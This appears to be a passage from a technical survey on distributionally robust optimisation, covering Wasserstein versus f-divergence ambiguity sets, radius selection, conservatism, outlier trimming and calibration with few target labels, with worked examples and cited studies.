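The link to regularisation also holds approximately for many nonlinear models. For the order-2 distance and smooth losses that don't grow too fast, Kuhn and colleagues prove that the worst-case risk at small radii is roughly the average loss plus $r$ times the root-mean-square slope of the loss at the training examples.

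### What one unit of radius buys

None of these penalties refers to groups. The set covers a subpopulation shift only if the adversary's budget is large enough to move people from one group to the other. In the example, raising group B's share by ten points means moving a tenth of the population 10 units, which requires a budget of 1. The same budget also allows very different changes.

| Change | Share of population affected | Cost per unit of probability | Total cost |
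|---|---|---|---|
| Raise group B's share from 10% to 20% | 10% | 10 | 1 |
| Move everyone slightly | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Change some labels, with $\kappa = 20$ | 5% | 20 | 1 |
| Move a few people very far | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 |

Only the first of these is a subpopulation shift. Moving everyone by one unit keeps the group shares the same but changes the distribution within both groups. It can also cause a conditional shift if people keep their labels while their features move.

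The harm from each change depends on the model's loss between the groups, where there may be no data. Suppose people can now be anywhere on the line between A and B. If the first model's loss rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.5 along the way, the worst-case risk is still $0.14 + 0.04r$. If the loss instead climbs to 0.5 within one unit of group A and stays there, the adversary can move all of group A by one unit, which uses 0.9 of the allowed radius. At a radius of 1, the worst-case risk is then 0.50 instead of 0.18. Both versions have the same losses on the source, calibration and deployment distributions.

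This can also change which model DRO chooses. If the second model's loss rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.3, DRO switches to it from the steady version of the first model at a radius of about 2.3, which lets group B reach a third of the population, as before. DRO switches from the steep version at about 0.18, which covers a rise of less than two points in group B's share. The second model happens to be better in this deployment, but the steepness of the first model's loss near group A is unrelated to whether group B will grow.

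A radius that fits one kind of shift may be far too large or too small for another. Suppose the calibration labels come from a clinic whose instrument reads one unit too high for everyone. A radius of 1 covers that error, but it also covers a rise in group B's share to 20%, which nobody has observed. If the groups were 100 units apart, the same radius would cover a rise to only 11%.

### How the two families differ

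A Wasserstein set with a finite radius can include a group that is missing from the source. Suppose group C lies 10 units from both A and B and will make up 20% of the deployment population. The set needs a radius of 1.9 to contain the deployment distribution if group C makes up 1% of the source, and 2 if it is absent. The chi-squared radius was 3.6 in the first case and infinite in the second. A Wasserstein set centred on the training sample can also contain a source distribution with continuous features, because new examples only have to be near old ones. But we still don't know group C's labels. The adversary forms the group by moving people from A and B, and it can either keep each person's label or change it, which adds $\kappa$ to the distance that person moves.

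A reweighting adversary also can't give an example a new label, so it can change how labels depend on features only where the source contains different labels for the same features. A Wasserstein adversary can change any label if $\kappa$ is finite. A large enough Wasserstein set can therefore include the retailer's deployment distribution, which has discounts that don't appear in the source and a different relationship between discounts and leaving. No KL or chi-squared set can include that distribution.

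When $\kappa$ is infinite, every distribution in the set has exactly the same overall mix of labels as the training data, as Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues point out. Suppose 10% of group A's labels are positive and 40% of group B's are. Raising group B's share by ten points raises the overall rate of positive labels by three points, so 3% of the population must change label. The shift's transport cost is now $1 + 0.03\kappa$, which is 1.6 at $\kappa = 20$ and infinite at $\kappa = \infty$. The ambiguity set behind ordinary norm regularisation, which has $\kappa = \infty$, therefore doesn't contain this subpopulation shift at any radius.

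Unlike f-divergence sets, Wasserstein sets also depend on the units of the features. Recording age in months instead of years leaves every weight $w(z)$ unchanged, but it multiplies distances along that feature by twelve. For the radius to have a meaning, the developer also has to decide how many years of age are equivalent to ten points of discount, and how many of either are equivalent to a changed label.

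Computation is usually harder as well. For KL and chi-squared, each term in the dual has a simple formula. In the Wasserstein dual, each term requires a search for the worst neighbour, and for a neural network the objective of this search can have many local peaks. Kuhn and colleagues describe a method that keeps $\lambda$ high, so that the objective has a single peak when the cost is squared Euclidean and the network is smooth, but this limits the method to small amounts of robustness. For the reweighting sets, though, stochastic gradient methods are unstable when applied directly to the dual.

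Even computing a Wasserstein distance can be hard. Between two samples, it can be found by solving a linear program. But computing the order-2 distance exactly between a continuous distribution and one with only two points is #P-hard, so an efficient algorithm is very unlikely to exist.

### How large a radius sampling error requires

Even without any shift, the set needs some radius to cover the source distribution. Kuhn and colleagues give a result for distributions without heavy tails. For a large enough sample, the set contains the source distribution with probability at least $1 - \eta$ if the radius is at least

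$$\left(\frac{\log(c_1/\eta)}{c_2\, n}\right)^{1/\max(2,\,d)}.$$

Here $d$ is the combined dimension of the features and label, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants that depend on $d$ and on the distribution's tails. For the distance of order 1, the case $d = 2$ requires a different, more complicated formula.

In high dimensions this radius shrinks slowly, because a new example usually falls in a gap between training examples, and the gaps narrow only at the rate $n^{-1/d}$. Halving the radius takes $2^d$ times as much data, or about a thousand times in 10 dimensions. In 20 dimensions, $n^{-1/d}$ is still 0.5 with a million examples. A sharper proof wouldn't help much, because the rate is essentially the best possible. The allowance for sampling error can therefore easily exceed the shift that the calibration labels are supposed to reveal.

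A radius of order $n^{-1/2}$ is enough for a weaker guarantee. Blanchet and colleagues derive it with a method called robust Wasserstein profile inference. They don't require the set to contain the source distribution. Let $\theta_*$ be the best parameter for the source. They only require the set to contain some distribution, possibly a different one, for which $\theta_*$ is also the best parameter. For a convex loss, the smallest radius that achieves this for a parameter $\theta$ is

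$$R_n(\theta) = \min_Q \left\{ W(Q, \hat P_n) \;:\; \mathbb{E}_Q[\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta, z)] = 0 \right\}.$$

They then set the radius so that $R_n(\theta_*)$ stays below it with, say, 95% probability. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) describes this as characterising the true distribution indirectly, through the optimality condition.

Estimating a mean with squared loss is the simplest case. The best estimate is $\theta_*$ if the distribution's mean is $\theta_*$. Sliding every point by the sample mean's error gives the sample that mean with the least movement, so $R_n(\theta_*)$ is the size of that error. For data with standard deviation $\sigma$, a radius of about $1.96\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ is enough 95% of the time.

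The same reasoning works in 20 dimensions. With a million examples and 20 independent features of standard deviation 1, the sample mean is typically off by about 0.0045. Shifting every point by that much corrects the mean but doesn't change the gaps between points. The set contains a distribution with the right mean but not the source distribution.

In practice $\theta_*$ is unknown, so Blanchet and colleagues derive the large-sample behaviour of $R_n(\theta_*)$ and bounds on it that don't depend on $\theta_*$. For the square-root lasso, the resulting regularisation weight is of order $\sqrt{\log d / n}$, where $d$ is the number of features. In their experiments this weight performed about as well as one chosen by cross-validation, which has to refit the model for many candidate weights.

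The smaller radius no longer guarantees coverage, so the simple argument for a certificate no longer applies. For linear and logistic regression, Blanchet and colleagues prove that, in large samples and with the chosen confidence, the lowest worst-case risk is within a constant times $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the lowest risk achievable on the source distribution. The lowest worst-case risk can be above or below that risk, so this result makes it a good estimate but not an upper bound.

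Restricting the models can restore an upper bound at a similar rate. A linear model uses the features only through the single number $\langle w, x \rangle$, so most gaps between examples don't affect it. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues also limit the size of the weights and obtain a bound whose rate doesn't depend on the dimension. This bound holds only for the restricted models, whereas a set that contains the source distribution gives a valid bound for any model.

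A radius sized for sampling error, such as the profile radius, does not account for distribution shift. In the one-dimensional mean example with $\sigma = 1$, the profile radius is about 0.02 for 10,000 examples. If the mean moves by 0.5 in deployment, the radius must be at least about 0.5 for the set to contain a distribution for which the new mean is optimal.

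## When a set is too conservative

Developers who choose a radius large enough to cover a real shift often find the resulting model too conservative. They usually respond by shrinking the radius, but the model can be too conservative for three different reasons. The set may be larger than the shift requires. It may have the wrong shape, so that even the smallest set that covers the shift contains many implausible distributions. Or a few corrupted training examples may largely determine the worst case.

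Reducing the radius fixes a set that is too large, as it would in the two-group example if deployment matched the calibration distribution. Shrinking a badly shaped set does not correct its shape, however, and corrupted examples still have the highest losses.

### A covering radius can be useless

In *Incorporating Unlabeled Data into Distributionally Robust Learning*, Charlie Frogner and colleagues trained a Wasserstein-robust logistic regression on 20 labelled cases from a breast cancer dataset and varied the radius of the ambiguity set. When the radius was still far below the distance from the 20 cases to the test data, the model gave both classes a probability of 0.5 for every patient. The radius that gave the test labels the highest likelihood was about 1% of that distance.

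The link to regularisation explains the collapse. For logistic regression with fixed labels and no intercept, DRO adds $r\|w\|_*$ to the average loss. At $w = 0$ the gradient of the average loss is $-\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i y_i x_i$, and moving away from zero pays only if this vector is longer than $r$. So every weight is zero once

$$r \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2}\left\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i\right\|.$$

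If the two classes are equally common and centred at $m$ and $-m$, this threshold is about a quarter of the distance between the centres. Coverage can require a much larger radius. Suppose there are 30 independent features, each with standard deviation 1 within a class, and the centres are 4 units apart. With 20 training examples, the weights typically vanish at a radius of about 1.2. But a new example is typically about 6 units from the nearest training example, so a set needs a radius of at least about 6 to contain the source distribution.

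Frogner and colleagues also tested DRO with the ideal radius. Across 14 datasets, they drew samples of up to 1,000 labelled examples, computed the smallest radius that would cover the full dataset, and trained with it. On all but one dataset, the classifier gave both classes equal probability at every sample size, and its certificate guaranteed a likelihood of only 0.5, the same as chance.

This counts against the proposal, because calibration labels could at best have estimated the radius these classifiers already had. Cross-validation, the standard way to choose a radius, selects the much smaller one that maximises likelihood. That radius gives a usable model, but it acts only as a regulariser and provides neither coverage nor a certificate.

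The experiments involved no deployment shift. The distance measured was between a small sample and the dataset it came from, so more source data would reduce it, though slowly when there are many features. The radius was no larger than coverage required, but a ball around 20 points contains too many distributions besides the true one, so the paper's remedy uses unlabelled data to cut away part of the ball.

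### A radius that cannot change the winner

Hu, Niu and colleagues proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2018) that, for sets that reweight the training data, the radius does not affect which classifier is best if the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one.

For chi-squared, the proof starts from the earlier formula, the mean loss plus $\sqrt{r}$ times its standard deviation. A classifier that is wrong on a fraction $e$ of the source has a mean loss of $e$ and a variance of $e(1-e)$, so its worst-case risk is

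$$q = e + \sqrt{r\,e(1-e)},$$

until it reaches 1, which happens at $e = 1/(1+r)$. Solving for $r$ gives the radius that the adversary needs to raise the error rate to $q$:

$$r = \frac{(q-e)^2}{e(1-e)}.$$

For a fixed $q$, this radius is a convex function of $e$ with a minimum of zero at $e = q$, so it falls as $e$ rises toward $q$. The adversary therefore needs a smaller radius to push a less accurate classifier to a given error rate. This means that the worst-case risk rises with $e$, and the classifier with the lowest source error has the lowest worst-case risk at every radius, until the worst-case risks reach 1 and tie. Hu and colleagues prove the result for f-divergences in general.

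If the losses in the two-group example are error rates, the first model is wrong on 10% of group A and 50% of group B, and the second on 20% and 30%. The table compares an adversary that can reweight individual examples with one that can only reweight the two groups.

| Chi-squared radius | First model, individuals | Second model, individuals | First model, groups | Second model, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
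| 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 1.78 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

In deployment, where group B makes up half the population, the second model is better. It never has the lower worst-case loss when the adversary reweights individuals, but it does when the adversary reweights groups and the radius exceeds about 0.6.

Calibration can still improve the certificate, because a smaller radius lowers the worst-case risk, but the developer gets the same model. Hu and colleagues point out that anyone who chooses a setting, such as the strength of regularisation, by its worst-case error rate will therefore choose the one with the lowest ordinary error rate.

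### Training on a smoother loss

Developers rarely train on the error rate because it is hard to optimise. They instead use a surrogate, such as the logistic loss or cross-entropy, and Hu and colleagues prove two theorems about how DRO behaves with a surrogate loss.

One theorem assumes that the developer knows the source distribution exactly and can choose any measurable function as the classifier. It also requires a differentiable $f$ and a surrogate from a broad family that includes the logistic, hinge and cross-entropy losses. Under these conditions, DRO has a solution that predicts the most likely label under the source distribution almost everywhere. ERM with the same surrogate makes the same predictions, and every other DRO solution does too wherever the worst-case distribution puts any probability.

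The other theorem applies to finite samples and ordinary model classes, including neural networks, as long as the model has a single numerical output. It shows that any stationary point of DRO is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss. This is because the adversary weights each example by $h(\ell)$, a non-decreasing function of its loss $\ell$. The gradient of the worst-case risk is therefore an average of $h(\ell)\nabla\ell$, which is also the gradient of an ordinary average loss whose slope is $h(\ell)$ times the original slope.

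For KL, the weights and the steeper loss are both proportional to $e^{\ell/\lambda}$. If $\ell$ is the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-y\langle w, x\rangle})$ and $\lambda = 1$, the steeper loss is $1 + e^{-y\langle w, x\rangle}$, which is the exponential loss plus a constant. DRO with a KL set can therefore amount to replacing the logistic loss with the exponential loss, which is used in boosting and is known to be sensitive to mislabelled examples.

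Real model classes are limited, which is a fair objection to the result for surrogate losses but not for error rates, since the theorem on error rates compares any two classifiers, whatever class they come from. A linear model usually can't predict the most likely label everywhere, so a steeper loss may move its boundary toward the difficult examples, which sometimes helps. In the simulation with the rotated boundary, f-divergence DRO beat ERM when the rotation was large. Hu and colleagues also agree that when the loss itself is what matters, as in regression, DRO can make a model more robust, though also extremely sensitive to outliers.

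Limiting what the adversary can change is a more reliable way to avoid the original result. Hu and colleagues propose what amounts to Group DRO with a radius, in which the adversary can change only the proportions of categories that the developer has named, as in the right half of the table. At moderate chi-squared radii, the worst-case risk is again a mean plus $\sqrt{r}$ times a standard deviation, but the standard deviation is now taken across the categories' risks, weighted by their shares. It is large when a classifier does much worse on some categories than on others, a difference the overall error rate doesn't reveal. Letting the adversary reweight only the features also avoids the original result if the labels are noisy. If the features determine the label, however, every conditional risk is 0 or 1 and the original result holds again.

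Hu and colleagues tested linear classifiers on eight datasets with a KL radius of 0.5, using the classes as the categories. Ordinary DRO had a higher source error than ERM on all eight, though only slightly on some, and it lowered the worst-case error over class proportions on only two. The structured set lowered that worst-case error on seven. On a letter recognition task, it reduced the worst-case error from 36.6% under ERM to 22.5% but raised the source error from 14.3% to 19.3%.

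A set with a sensible shape can still be too large. In a version of the letter task with finer categories, the structured method reduced the worst-case error from 52.1% to 43.0% but nearly doubled the ordinary error, from 17.5% to 34.2%. This happened even though the test favoured the structured method, since the evaluation used the same categories and radius as the training.

None of this applies directly to Wasserstein sets, because their adversary can push a correctly classified example across the boundary. A classifier that keeps its boundary far from most examples can therefore have a lower worst-case error than one that makes fewer mistakes. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) draws this contrast with Hu and colleagues' result and links Wasserstein sets closely to adversarial training, in which a model learns from examples altered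 to mislead it.

### When bad data drive the worst case

Suppose 2% of the training labels are wrong and the model has a high loss on those examples. A chi-squared adversary can raise their share of the training weight to $0.02 + \sqrt{r \times 0.02 \times 0.98}$, which is about 7% at a radius of 0.11, 21% at 1.78 and 44% at 9. A smaller radius limits this damage, but it limits protection for a real group that makes up 2% of the population just as much, because the same formula applies.

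In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) looked for this effect in COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. They trained a small neural network with ERM, CVaR and chi-squared DRO and tracked its accuracy on four overlapping groups defined by race and sex. Both DRO methods were less accurate than ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. Their training and test losses fell steadily, so optimiser failure was an unlikely cause.

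The researchers then trained a model with ERM, deleted the 200 training examples with the highest loss, and repeated this four more times, removing 1,000 of the 5,049 examples in total. DRO was stable and accurate on the remaining data. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, ERM got only slightly worse, but DRO became inaccurate and unstable again.

The deletion test is weak evidence, since removing the hardest fifth of a dataset probably removes many correctly labelled people along with the errors. The flipped labels are better evidence because the researchers knew they were wrong, although 20% is a high rate of error.

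Their remedy, distributional and outlier robust optimisation (DORO), puts a minimum in front of the maximum. The developer names a fraction $\epsilon$ of the data that may be corrupted, and the method finds the lowest worst-case risk that removing such a fraction could produce:

$$\min_{P'} \left\{ \max_{Q:\, D(Q, P') \le r} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;:\; P = (1-\epsilon)P' + \epsilon \tilde P \text{ for some } \tilde P \right\}.$$

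Here $P$ is the contaminated training distribution, and $\tilde P$ can be any distribution. In practice, the algorithm sorts each batch by loss, drops the fraction $\epsilon$ with the highest losses, solves the usual dual for the rest, and takes a gradient step. With $\epsilon = 0.02$ and a CVaR set for groups that make up at least a tenth of the population, it drops the 2% of examples with the highest losses and trains on the worst tenth of the rest.

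DORO had higher worst-group accuracy than the matching DRO method in all six comparisons, which covered COMPAS, the face dataset CelebA and a dataset of online comments. The largest gain was for CVaR on CelebA, from 66.4% to 72.2%. For chi-squared on CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose only from 67.8% to 68.3%, well within the margin of error, and average accuracy fell slightly. Training also became steadier. With chi-squared on CelebA, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across epochs fell from 19.1 points to 13.0.

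Trimming discards examples with high loss, whether they are corrupted or just rare. CelebA's smallest group makes up about 0.8% of the data, and some of the experiments set $\epsilon$ to 1%, enough to discard that whole group if the model did badly on it. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA peaked at $\epsilon = 0.5\%$ and then fell.

The set that performed best was also much smaller than the one that guarantees coverage. Covering a group that makes up 0.8% of the data requires allowing weights up to 125, but both versions of DORO did best when sized for groups of 25%, which for CVaR caps the weights at 4. The breast cancer data also showed a large gap between the best radius and the one that guarantees coverage. Finding the best size required extra labels too, because Zhai and colleagues chose their models using validation data that recorded group membership. None of the methods they tried without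 those records was satisfactory.

They do prove guarantees. If the loss has enough bounded moments, the model that minimises the DORO objective has a worst-case risk on clean data close to the best possible, and the gap shrinks at the optimal rate as $\epsilon$ falls. Their bound on the worst group's risk is much weaker. For a smallest group with share $a$, it is the larger of three times the DORO risk and

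$$\frac{3\sigma}{a}\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}},$$

where $\sigma^2$ bounds the mean squared loss. With $a = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the second quantity is about $3\sigma$, so the bound reveals nothing about an error rate unless $\sigma^2$ is below about 0.11.

### What later work confirmed and revised

*Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) reports the same instability in models that predict how long patients will survive. Its simulation drew 90% of 3,000 training cases from one group, 8% from another and 2% from an outlier distribution. Chi-squared DRO fluctuated widely during training, as did the paper's own method with trimming turned off. With 5% trimming, the paper's method became stable. Its C-index on the worse-served group was close to 0.70, compared with about 0.55 for a standard survival model.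 The C-index measures ranking quality, and 0.5 is chance.

For losses that are simple averages over examples, the method includes the CVaR version of DORO as a special case. On one real medical dataset with artificial outliers, a linear version of the method achieved a worst-group C-index of 0.613, compared with 0.574 for chi-squared DRO. On a second such dataset, the difference was negligible (0.631 compared with 0.626). These results confirm that outliers destabilise DRO and that trimming can help. But because the researchers added the outliers themselves, the results don't establish how often outliers destabilise DRO in uncorrupted benchmarks.

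Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, point out that DORO's guarantees concern the exact minimum of its objective, but the published algorithm has no proof that it gets near that minimum. They also object to handling corrupted training data by enlarging the ambiguity set. One earlier method does this by extending a Wasserstein set to include distributions that differ arbitrarily in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the data. They prove that as the radius for real shift goes to zero, this method becomes a variant of CVaR, which gives outliers more weight when it should give them less.

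Their alternative first corrects the training data's influence, then allows for a shift. It handles linear predictors with convex losses of bounded slope, and replaces certain averages in the training updates with estimates that resist corruption. If the features have bounded variance in every direction, its worst-case risk on clean data is within a constant times $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the best possible, even when an adversary replaces a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training examples. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) instead adds DORO's trimming to a Bayesian form of DRO and proves convergence, assuming that trimming removes the outliers' destabilising effect in large samples.

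*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) identifies a problem that clean data would not solve. It considers a linear model with more parameters than training examples, trained by gradient descent on squared loss. Each update adds some combination of the training examples' feature vectors. If those vectors are linearly independent, only one model reachable in this way fits every label exactly. Any reweighting method that drives the training error to zero therefore ends at the same model as ERM, whatever the radius of its ambiguity set. The paper extends the result to classification and to very wide neural networks, and shows that regularisation makes a real difference only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. The DORO experiments may have avoided this outcome by keeping the model from the best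 epoch instead of the last.

Outliers can also inflate the radius. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience* (2025) notes that outliers far from the normal data increase the Wasserstein distance between the training sample and the true distribution, so the set needs a larger radius to contain that distribution. If 1% of the training examples are corrupted and lie 1,000 units from where they belong, they add about 10 to the distance. In the two-group example, where the groups are 10 units apart, a radius of 9 is enough to move everyone in group A to group B. A developer who calibrated the radius by measuring the distance from the raw training sample to the new labels would mistake these errors for a very large shift.

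## What a few target labels reveal about the radius

"Calibration" can mean any of three ways of choosing a radius from target labels. In each, the developer has plentiful source data and $m$ calibration labels.

- Distance estimation: measure how far the calibration distribution lies from the source distribution, add a margin for sampling error, and use the total as the radius.
- Held-out selection: train a model at each of several radii and keep the radius whose model has the lowest average loss on the calibration labels.
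- Coverage matching: split the calibration labels into batches and keep the smallest radius whose certificate is at least as high as the average loss on most of them, say 90%.

Only distance estimation aims at coverage. If the margin is valid, the ambiguity set contains the calibration distribution with the stated probability, and when it does, the certificate holds on that distribution for any model. With enough labels, held-out selection finds a model whose loss on the calibration distribution is close to the best of the candidates, but it gives no guarantee about the set. Coverage matching tests only the certificate for one model. That certificate can pass because the model happens to do well, even if the set leaves out the calibration distribution.

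### Forty labels, eight from group B

Suppose the developer in the two-group example collects 40 calibration labels, and 8 of them come from group B. The observed share is 20%, which matches the true share. The exact 95% interval for the true share is about 9% to 36%. Group B's source share of 10% is inside this interval, so the developer can't even conclude from these labels that the population has changed.

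A developer who ignored the margin would use a chi-squared radius of 0.11 and quote a certificate of 0.18 for the first model. That works for this sample. But when the true share is 20%, a sample of 40 contains fewer than 8 people from group B about 44% of the time, which makes the set too small. About 8% of the time the sample contains 4 or fewer, and the developer would conclude that no protection is needed.

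Using the upper end of the interval, 35.7%, gives a radius and a certificate of

$$r = \frac{(0.357 - 0.1)^2}{0.09} \approx 0.73, \qquad 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.357 \approx 0.24.$$

Most of this radius is margin, since a radius of 0.11 would be enough to cover the shift. With 400 labels and the same observed share, the interval would run from about 16% to 24%, the radius would be about 0.23, and the certificate would be about 0.20.

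The margin can also change which model DRO chooses. DRO switches to the second model once the set includes populations that are more than a third group B. It therefore chooses the second model at 35.7%, with a certificate that is also about 0.24. But a certificate needs only an upper limit on the share, and the one-sided 95% limit is about 33.2%, just low enough for DRO to keep the first model. So with 40 labels, the model the developer deploys depends on the statistical convention used to set the limit.

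This calculation counts members of group B and takes the loss within each group from the source data. It doesn't use the labels themselves, so unlabelled target records would work just as well if they showed group membership. The labels are useful for checking that nothing changed within the groups, but eight are too few for a precise check. If the model is wrong on four of the eight, the 95% interval for its error rate on group B runs from about 16% to 84%.

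A developer who doesn't trust the source's group losses can bound the average loss directly. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true mean, adds about 0.19 to the average of 40 losses between 0 and 1. An observed average of 0.18 then gives a 95% upper bound of 0.37, compared with 0.24 under the assumption of a pure subpopulation shift.

### Groups that don't appear in the sample

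The probability that a sample of $m$ labels misses a group with share $p$ is $(1-p)^m$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/m$. So if none of the 40 labels comes from group C, that group's share of the calibration distribution could still be about 7%.

Protecting against this can require a larger radius than protecting against everything the labels did show. If group C makes up 0.1% of the source, a rise to 7.2% requires a chi-squared radius of about 5.1, seven times the radius for group B. If the model has a loss of 1 on group C, a share of 7.2% would add about 0.06 to the average loss, more than the rise from source to calibration in the example.

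### Why whole distributions are hard to measure

Most developers can't be sure that two groups describe the whole shift, so they might prefer to estimate the distance between the full distributions. Suppose they divide the data into $K$ cells, where cell $k$ has source share $p_k$, and compare these shares with the shares $\hat q_k$ in the calibration sample. The estimated chi-squared divergence is $\sum_k (\hat q_k - p_k)^2/p_k$. If there is no shift at all, each $\hat q_k$ has variance $p_k(1-p_k)/m$, so the estimate averages

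$$\sum_{k=1}^K \frac{1 - p_k}{m} = \frac{K-1}{m}.$$

With 40 labels, the average error is 0.025 for two groups, about 1.2 for 50 cells, and about 26 for the 1,024 cells that ten yes-or-no features produce. The shift in the example is only 0.11. Subtracting the average error doesn't solve the problem, because the estimate also fluctuates. With 50 equally common cells, its standard deviation is about 0.24, more than twice the size of the shift. With continuous features, the estimate is infinite. The Wasserstein distance stays finite, but it converges at the slow rates given earlier, so 40 points in many dimensions are still far from the distribution that generated them.

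Averages are much easier to estimate. Let $g$ be any test function with values between 0 and 1, such as an indicator of membership in group B. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its average over $m$ labels is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2J/\delta)}{2m}}$$

of its true mean, simultaneously for $J$ such functions chosen in advance. The number of features doesn't appear. With 40 labels and $\delta = 0.05$, the error is at most about 0.21 for one function and 0.26 for five.

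A change in one of these averages also gives a lower limit on the distance. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, if the mean of $g$ differs by $\Delta$ between source and calibration, the chi-squared divergence is at least $\Delta^2/\mathrm{Var}_P(g)$. For membership in group B this is $0.1^2/0.09 \approx 0.11$, which is exactly the divergence in the example. If $g$ never changes by more than 1 per unit of transport cost, the Wasserstein distance is at least $|\Delta|$. Test functions can therefore show that a radius is too small but not that it is large enough, because the population may have changed in a way that leaves all their averages the same. Treating the lower limit as the distance means assuming that the chosen groups or functions capture the whole shift.

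In *Welfare at Risk*, Lambros and Melo (2026) simulated how much sampling noise adds to the radius when the groups capture the whole shift. They bounded a policy's average effect on the worst-affected quarter of a population in eight markets. In the target population, half the people from the two best-off markets had moved to the two worst-off ones. The true average effect on the worst-affected quarter was −0.206, but the bound without robustness was −0.091, which understated the harm.

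Their definition of chi-squared includes a factor of ½. Without it, the size of the shift was 0.16, but a radius of about 0.06 was enough for the bound to hold when the source shares were known exactly. A certificate for a single number can therefore hold at a radius well below the one needed for coverage. When the source shares came from a finite sample, the bound needed a larger radius to hold in 95% of 300 simulated samples.

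| Size of the source sample | Radius for a valid bound in 95% of samples |
|---|---|
| Known exactly | 0.06 |
| 600 | 0.12 |
| 150 | 0.18 |
| 40 | 0.40 |

With a radius of zero, the bound almost never held at any sample size. With 40 examples, most of the radius is an allowance for noise. However, the samples came from the source population, and the researchers knew the true target when they worked out which radius was enough. The simulation therefore measures how much margin noise requires, but it doesn't test whether a developer could find the right radius from target labels.

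For known groups, Lambros and Melo also give a radius based on sample size alone. For $K$ groups, the radius is the $1-\alpha$ quantile of the chi-squared distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom, divided by the sample size. In large samples, a chi-squared set with this radius around the observed group shares contains the true shares with probability about $1-\alpha$. With 40 labels and 95% coverage, the radius is about 0.10 for two groups and 0.35 for eight.

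### Choosing by held-out loss

Held-out selection avoids measuring any distance. Suppose the developer trains ten models on source data, one at each of ten radii, and then compares them on 40 calibration labels. The labels had no part in the training, so the bound for test functions applies with each model's loss as a function. With $J = 10$ it gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(20/0.05)}{80}} \approx 0.27.$$

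With 95% probability, every model's observed loss is within 0.27 of its true loss, so the model with the lowest observed loss is at most about 0.55 worse than the best of the ten. These bounds are nearly useless when losses lie between 0 and 1. Reducing the 0.27 to 0.02 would take about 7,500 labels.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case. Real comparisons are usually less noisy, but the noise can still make the worse model look better. In the version of the example where each prediction is right or wrong, the two models have error rates of 18% and 22% on the calibration distribution. If their errors are independent within each group, the worse model does better on 40 labels about a third of the time, counting ties as coin flips.

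More labels would fix that, but they wouldn't ensure coverage. In the original example, every chi-squared radius from 0 to about 0.6 makes DRO choose the first model. These radii therefore have the same held-out loss however many labels the developer collects, but their certificates range from 0.14 to 0.23. A developer who chose the smallest radius would report a certificate of 0.14 for a model whose loss on the calibration distribution is 0.18.

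Held-out selection is a version of cross-validation. When each decision depends on observed features, there is usually no sample of outcomes for the exact features at hand, so the standard ways of choosing a radius may not find the best one for that case. Kannan, Bayraksan and Luedtke (2020) point this out in *Residuals-based distributionally robust optimization with covariate information* and propose three other selection methods that work better in their experiments.

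In *Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Individualized Treatment Rules*, Mo, Qi and Liu (2020) proposed held-out selection with a small target sample. Their rules assign one of two treatments to each patient, and the adversary reweights patients by their features. They limit the root-mean-square weight to a constant $c$, equivalent to a chi-squared radius of $c^2 - 1$. They train a rule at each of many values of $c$ and keep the one that does best on the target sample.

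In an example with two features, a rule trained at $c = 20$ did anywhere from 37 percentage points worse to 85 points better than the standard rule, depending on how the population shifted, with performance measured as a share of the best achievable value. Using 50 labelled target cases to choose $c$ changed the range to between 2 points worse and 82 points better, which removed nearly all of the harm and kept most of the benefit.

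The larger simulations used 1,000 training patients, ten features and 50 calibration cases. Random treatment would score 0 in the following table, and scores are comparable only within a row.

| Target population | Standard rule | Calibrated rule | Best linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the source | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Large shift in two features | 1.57 | 8.37 | 9.27 |
| One subgroup's share falls from 75% to 10% | 1.14 | 1.27 | 1.67 |

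In the second row, 50 labels sufficed because the standard rule was so poor that even a noisy comparison was enough to reject it. When the population hadn't changed, the same noise sometimes led to an unnecessarily robust rule, and calibration made the result worse.

Mo and colleagues also calibrated without target outcomes, using the target patients' features and treatment effects predicted from source data. This reduced the noise, and the score in the first row rose from 0.84 to 0.92. In the third row, the subgroups responded differently to treatment but couldn't be identified from the features. A change in their shares therefore caused a conditional shift, and the score fell from 1.27 to 1.16. So outcome labels can help when the relation between features and outcomes changes, but otherwise they add noise.

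The real-data test was less encouraging. The researchers trained rules on 651 patients from an HIV trial that enrolled mostly men, calibrated them on 50 women and tested them on another 22, repeating this 1,500 times. The average rise in CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, was 10.6 per cubic millimetre of blood under the standard rule, 11.8 under the calibrated rule and 13.9 with the value of $c$ that was best in hindsight. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.8, so the gain from calibration is uncertain. The calibrated values of $c$ were not close to the best one, and the researchers suggest that a few extreme outcomes may have made the comparison on 50 women too variable.

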